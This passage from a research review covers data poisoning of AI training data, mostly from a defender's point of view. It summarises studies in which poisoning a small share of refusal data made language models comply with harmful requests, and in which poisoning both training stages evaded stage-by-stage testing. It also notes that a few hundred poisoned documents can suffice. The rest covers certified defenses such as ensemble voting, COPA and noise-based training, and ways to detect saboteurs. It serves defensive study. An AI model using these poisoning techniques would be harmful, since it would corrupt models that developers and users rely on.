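Many of these experiments gave the attacker more power than a contributor normally has. Kalra and colleagues assumed someone who could edit the whole dataset and later change part of what the car saw. Zhou and colleagues assumed someone who could train an agent beforehand, although an attacker with access to 1% of the data still achieved 86% of the full effect. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies poisoned preferences for image generators, calls an attacker's access to the crowdsourced workforce a premise, "not a verifiable fact". The documented misconduct in paid AI training work has been fraud and carelessness, not sabotage. But *PoisonBench* (2024) points out that model owners usually lack a full history of their preference data, so they may be unable to rule out sabotage.

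Later training can also undo the damage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained first on example answers and then on preferences. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made it comply in over 90% of the targeted cases. Training on clean preferences then reduced that rate almost to zero. Poisoning 5% of the data used to train a reward model had no meaningful effect by itself. But when both stages contained poisoned data, the harmful behaviour returned. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore wrongly conclude that both are safe.

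It is less clear whether honest data dilute the harm. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and concludes that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. In the hidden-preference experiments of Draganov and colleagues, the share mattered more. Doubling the honest data would help if the harm depends on the share, but not if it depends on the number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) acknowledges that it does not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic later training.

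Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that average success rates over random targets hide large differences in how vulnerable the targets are. They recommend that developers identify the most vulnerable targets in advance, because an attack on one target does not show up in the overall distribution of the data.

### Letting separately trained models vote

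A developer who cannot find the saboteurs can still limit each one's influence. Suppose the developer sorts 100 contributors into 11 groups, trains a separate model on each group's data, and has the 11 models vote on every action. Each saboteur's data reach only one model. If eight models vote to fetch an onion and three vote to wait, a saboteur can at worst switch one vote from fetching to waiting, which reduces the five-vote margin by two.

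| Corrupted models | Worst possible vote | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 3 | Fetch |
| 1 | 7 to 4 | Fetch |
| 2 | 6 to 5 | Fetch |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | Wait |

K corrupted models cannot change the action if the winning margin is greater than 2K. The margin here is 5, so two corrupted models cannot change the action but three can. The rule also applies to an old log that may already contain sabotage. If the developer observes a vote of 8 to 3 and at most two models are corrupted, clean data would have led to the same action.

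This guarantee does not depend on an outcome score, so it also covers harm that the score does not measure. It holds in situations absent from the log too, because the developer can count the votes whenever the system acts. A robot could stop and ask for help when the vote margin is too small. But the guarantee means only that sabotage did not change the action, not that the action is good. If no honest contributor has shown what to do in a one-pot kitchen, all 11 models may be wrong.

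The method works best when saboteurs are few. With 25 saboteurs among the 100 contributors, random sorting would leave only about one of the 11 models free of their data. Training a separate model for each contributor would limit the saboteurs to 25 votes out of 100, but each model would learn from only one person's data. A saboteur with duplicate accounts in three groups could also overturn the vote in the example.

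In team data, a saboteur can also affect partners' recordings. If Dee blocks Ana, Ana's recording includes situations that Dee created, and it may go to a different model from Dee's. A saboteur who has played with ten partners could therefore influence up to 11 models, even though the partners' own actions are honest. To restore the guarantee, the developer would have to put everyone who had played together in the same group, which in the invented log would include all four players.

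### What the guarantees cost

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical guarantees of this kind for offline reinforcement learning. It sorts recordings rather than contributors, so a saboteur with 20 recordings could affect up to 20 models. For each action, COPA calculates how many recordings can be altered without changing that action. It can also calculate a minimum total score, but only when the same actions always have the same results.

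One version of COPA counts votes separately at each moment, and another adds up votes from several recent moments. The researchers tested both on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a driving simulation called Highway. The table gives average scores without poisoning.

| Task | One model | 50 models, separate votes | 50 models, votes added over four moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
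| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

Separate votes reduced performance slightly in Freeway and not at all in Highway. Breakout scores varied so much between runs that the fall from 97.6 to 60.3 is only about 1.4 standard errors. Adding up votes works when the best action stays the same from one moment to the next, as it often does in Freeway, but it seriously reduced performance in the other two tasks.

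Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit each recording's influence by adding random noise during training. The technique comes from differential privacy, which was designed to prevent a published result from revealing much about any one person's data. If the model's average score is J, one form of the guarantee is that poisoning cannot reduce the average below

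e^(−ε) × (J − bδ)

where b is the highest possible score and δ is a small probability. The quantity ε increases with the number of altered recordings that the guarantee must cover, and more noise reduces it. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.69, the guaranteed score is half of J.

The method can also provide guarantees for single actions and cover changes to individual moments within a recording. Its guaranteed average score applies even when chance affects the results, unlike COPA's minimum score. The table compares the two methods in Liu and colleagues' own tests, but those scores cannot be compared with the ones above.

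| Game | Training method | Average score | Altered recordings tolerated per action, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No protection | 20.1 | No guarantee |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Moderate noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | No protection | 385.4 | No guarantee |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Moderate noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
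| Breakout | High noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At about the same score, moderate noise protected against nearly six times as many altered recordings as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. Protection lowered the score by roughly a fifth in Freeway. In Breakout, it lowered the score by about a sixth with moderate noise and 30% with high noise.

Liu and colleagues also report a much larger advantage over COPA in Freeway, where their method guarantees at least half the normal score with 7.17% of recordings poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But their Freeway dataset has 976 recordings, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one recording. The two percentages therefore probably refer to datasets of very different sizes, so the table is a better comparison.

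Both methods assume a known limit on the number of altered recordings. Most guarantees of this kind also assume that an attacker chooses the bad data in advance. That assumption suits a closed log, but not a company that keeps collecting data from contributors who can see how the model changes. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) provides guarantees against attackers who adapt, but so far only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers.

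### Guarantees for preference data

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gave the first proven guarantees for an agent that learns from a fixed set of preferences, some of them corrupted. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to several agents. In its setting, an attacker can change a share ε of the data in any way, including the recordings and the preferences.

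Damage here means the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. If the log covers all kinds of behaviour well, the worst-case damage grows almost in proportion to ε, the corrupted share of the data. If the log covers only a stable set of strategies and departures from it by one agent at a time, the damage can grow with √ε. Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% would cut the part of the bound that depends on ε by roughly three-quarters in the first case and by half in the second.

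These results are theoretical, and two of the three algorithms would need too much computation to be practical. Still, the results show that good coverage makes a log more resistant to sabotage, even if the developer never finds out who was responsible.

### Which extra evidence helps most

Tolerant training limits the harm without identifying the saboteurs. To find saboteurs whose harm doesn't affect the scores, the developer needs other evidence. Three common options are watching a sample of recordings, adding trusted demonstrations and running new trials, each of which helps with different problems.

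| Problem | Spot checks | Trusted demonstrations | Fresh trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low team score, unclear blame | Help if the sabotage is visible | Provide a standard for comparison | Separate regular partners |
| Harm only in situations absent from the log | No help | Help if they cover those situations | Help if the organiser recreates those situations |
| Harm that the score does not measure | Help if reviewers look for it | Help if they show the correct conduct | Help only with a new measure |
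| Harmless-looking data that mislead the model | Little help | May reduce the data's weight | Test the trained model, not the contributor |

Spot checks are especially efficient against part-time saboteurs. If a saboteur spoils one recording in ten, watching 22 random recordings gives a 90% chance of seeing at least one spoiled game. In the earlier calculation, detection from scores alone required 2,500 games per player when each spoiled game lowered the score by as much as the typical chance variation. If the saboteur spoils one recording in 100, the reviewer has to watch 230 for the same 90% chance. The sample should be random, because checking only low-scoring games would miss sabotage that leaves the score intact.

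These figures assume that the reviewer always recognises sabotage. A reviewer who notices only half of it needs to check 45 recordings instead of 22. If the reviewer also mistakes 1% of honest recordings for sabotage, 22 checks per contributor will wrongly flag about 20% of honest contributors, so a flagged recording needs a second opinion.

Trusted demonstrations can improve a model without anyone reviewing the rest of the log. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish a small vetted set from the other recordings, then gives more weight to recordings that resemble the vetted ones. The method requires no knowledge of how anyone corrupted the data. *dataRLsec* (2026), which applies the same method, warns that the method assumes a fixed pattern of contamination and may be less effective against finely designed attacks. A saboteur whose recordings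 closely resembled the vetted ones would keep most of their influence, and the weighting would also reduce the influence of honest players who play unusually.

If the contributors are still available, running new trials is the most informative option, though the data are then no longer purely offline. Reshuffling the teams separates regular partners, but the organiser would also have to change the kitchen to tell T from s.

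Using the old log to narrow the list of suspects can reduce the number of new games needed. Testing all 100 players took 1,250 games in the easiest case considered earlier. If the log narrows the list to five, about 16 new games per suspect give the same 90% chance of detection. That is about 80 games in total if each suspect plays with trusted partners. But the log can narrow the list only if the sabotage affected the scores. Human saboteurs who suspect a test can also avoid detection by cooking well until it is over. A program with fixed rules cannot do this, but the test will detect its sabotage only if the new games include the situations in which the program does harm.
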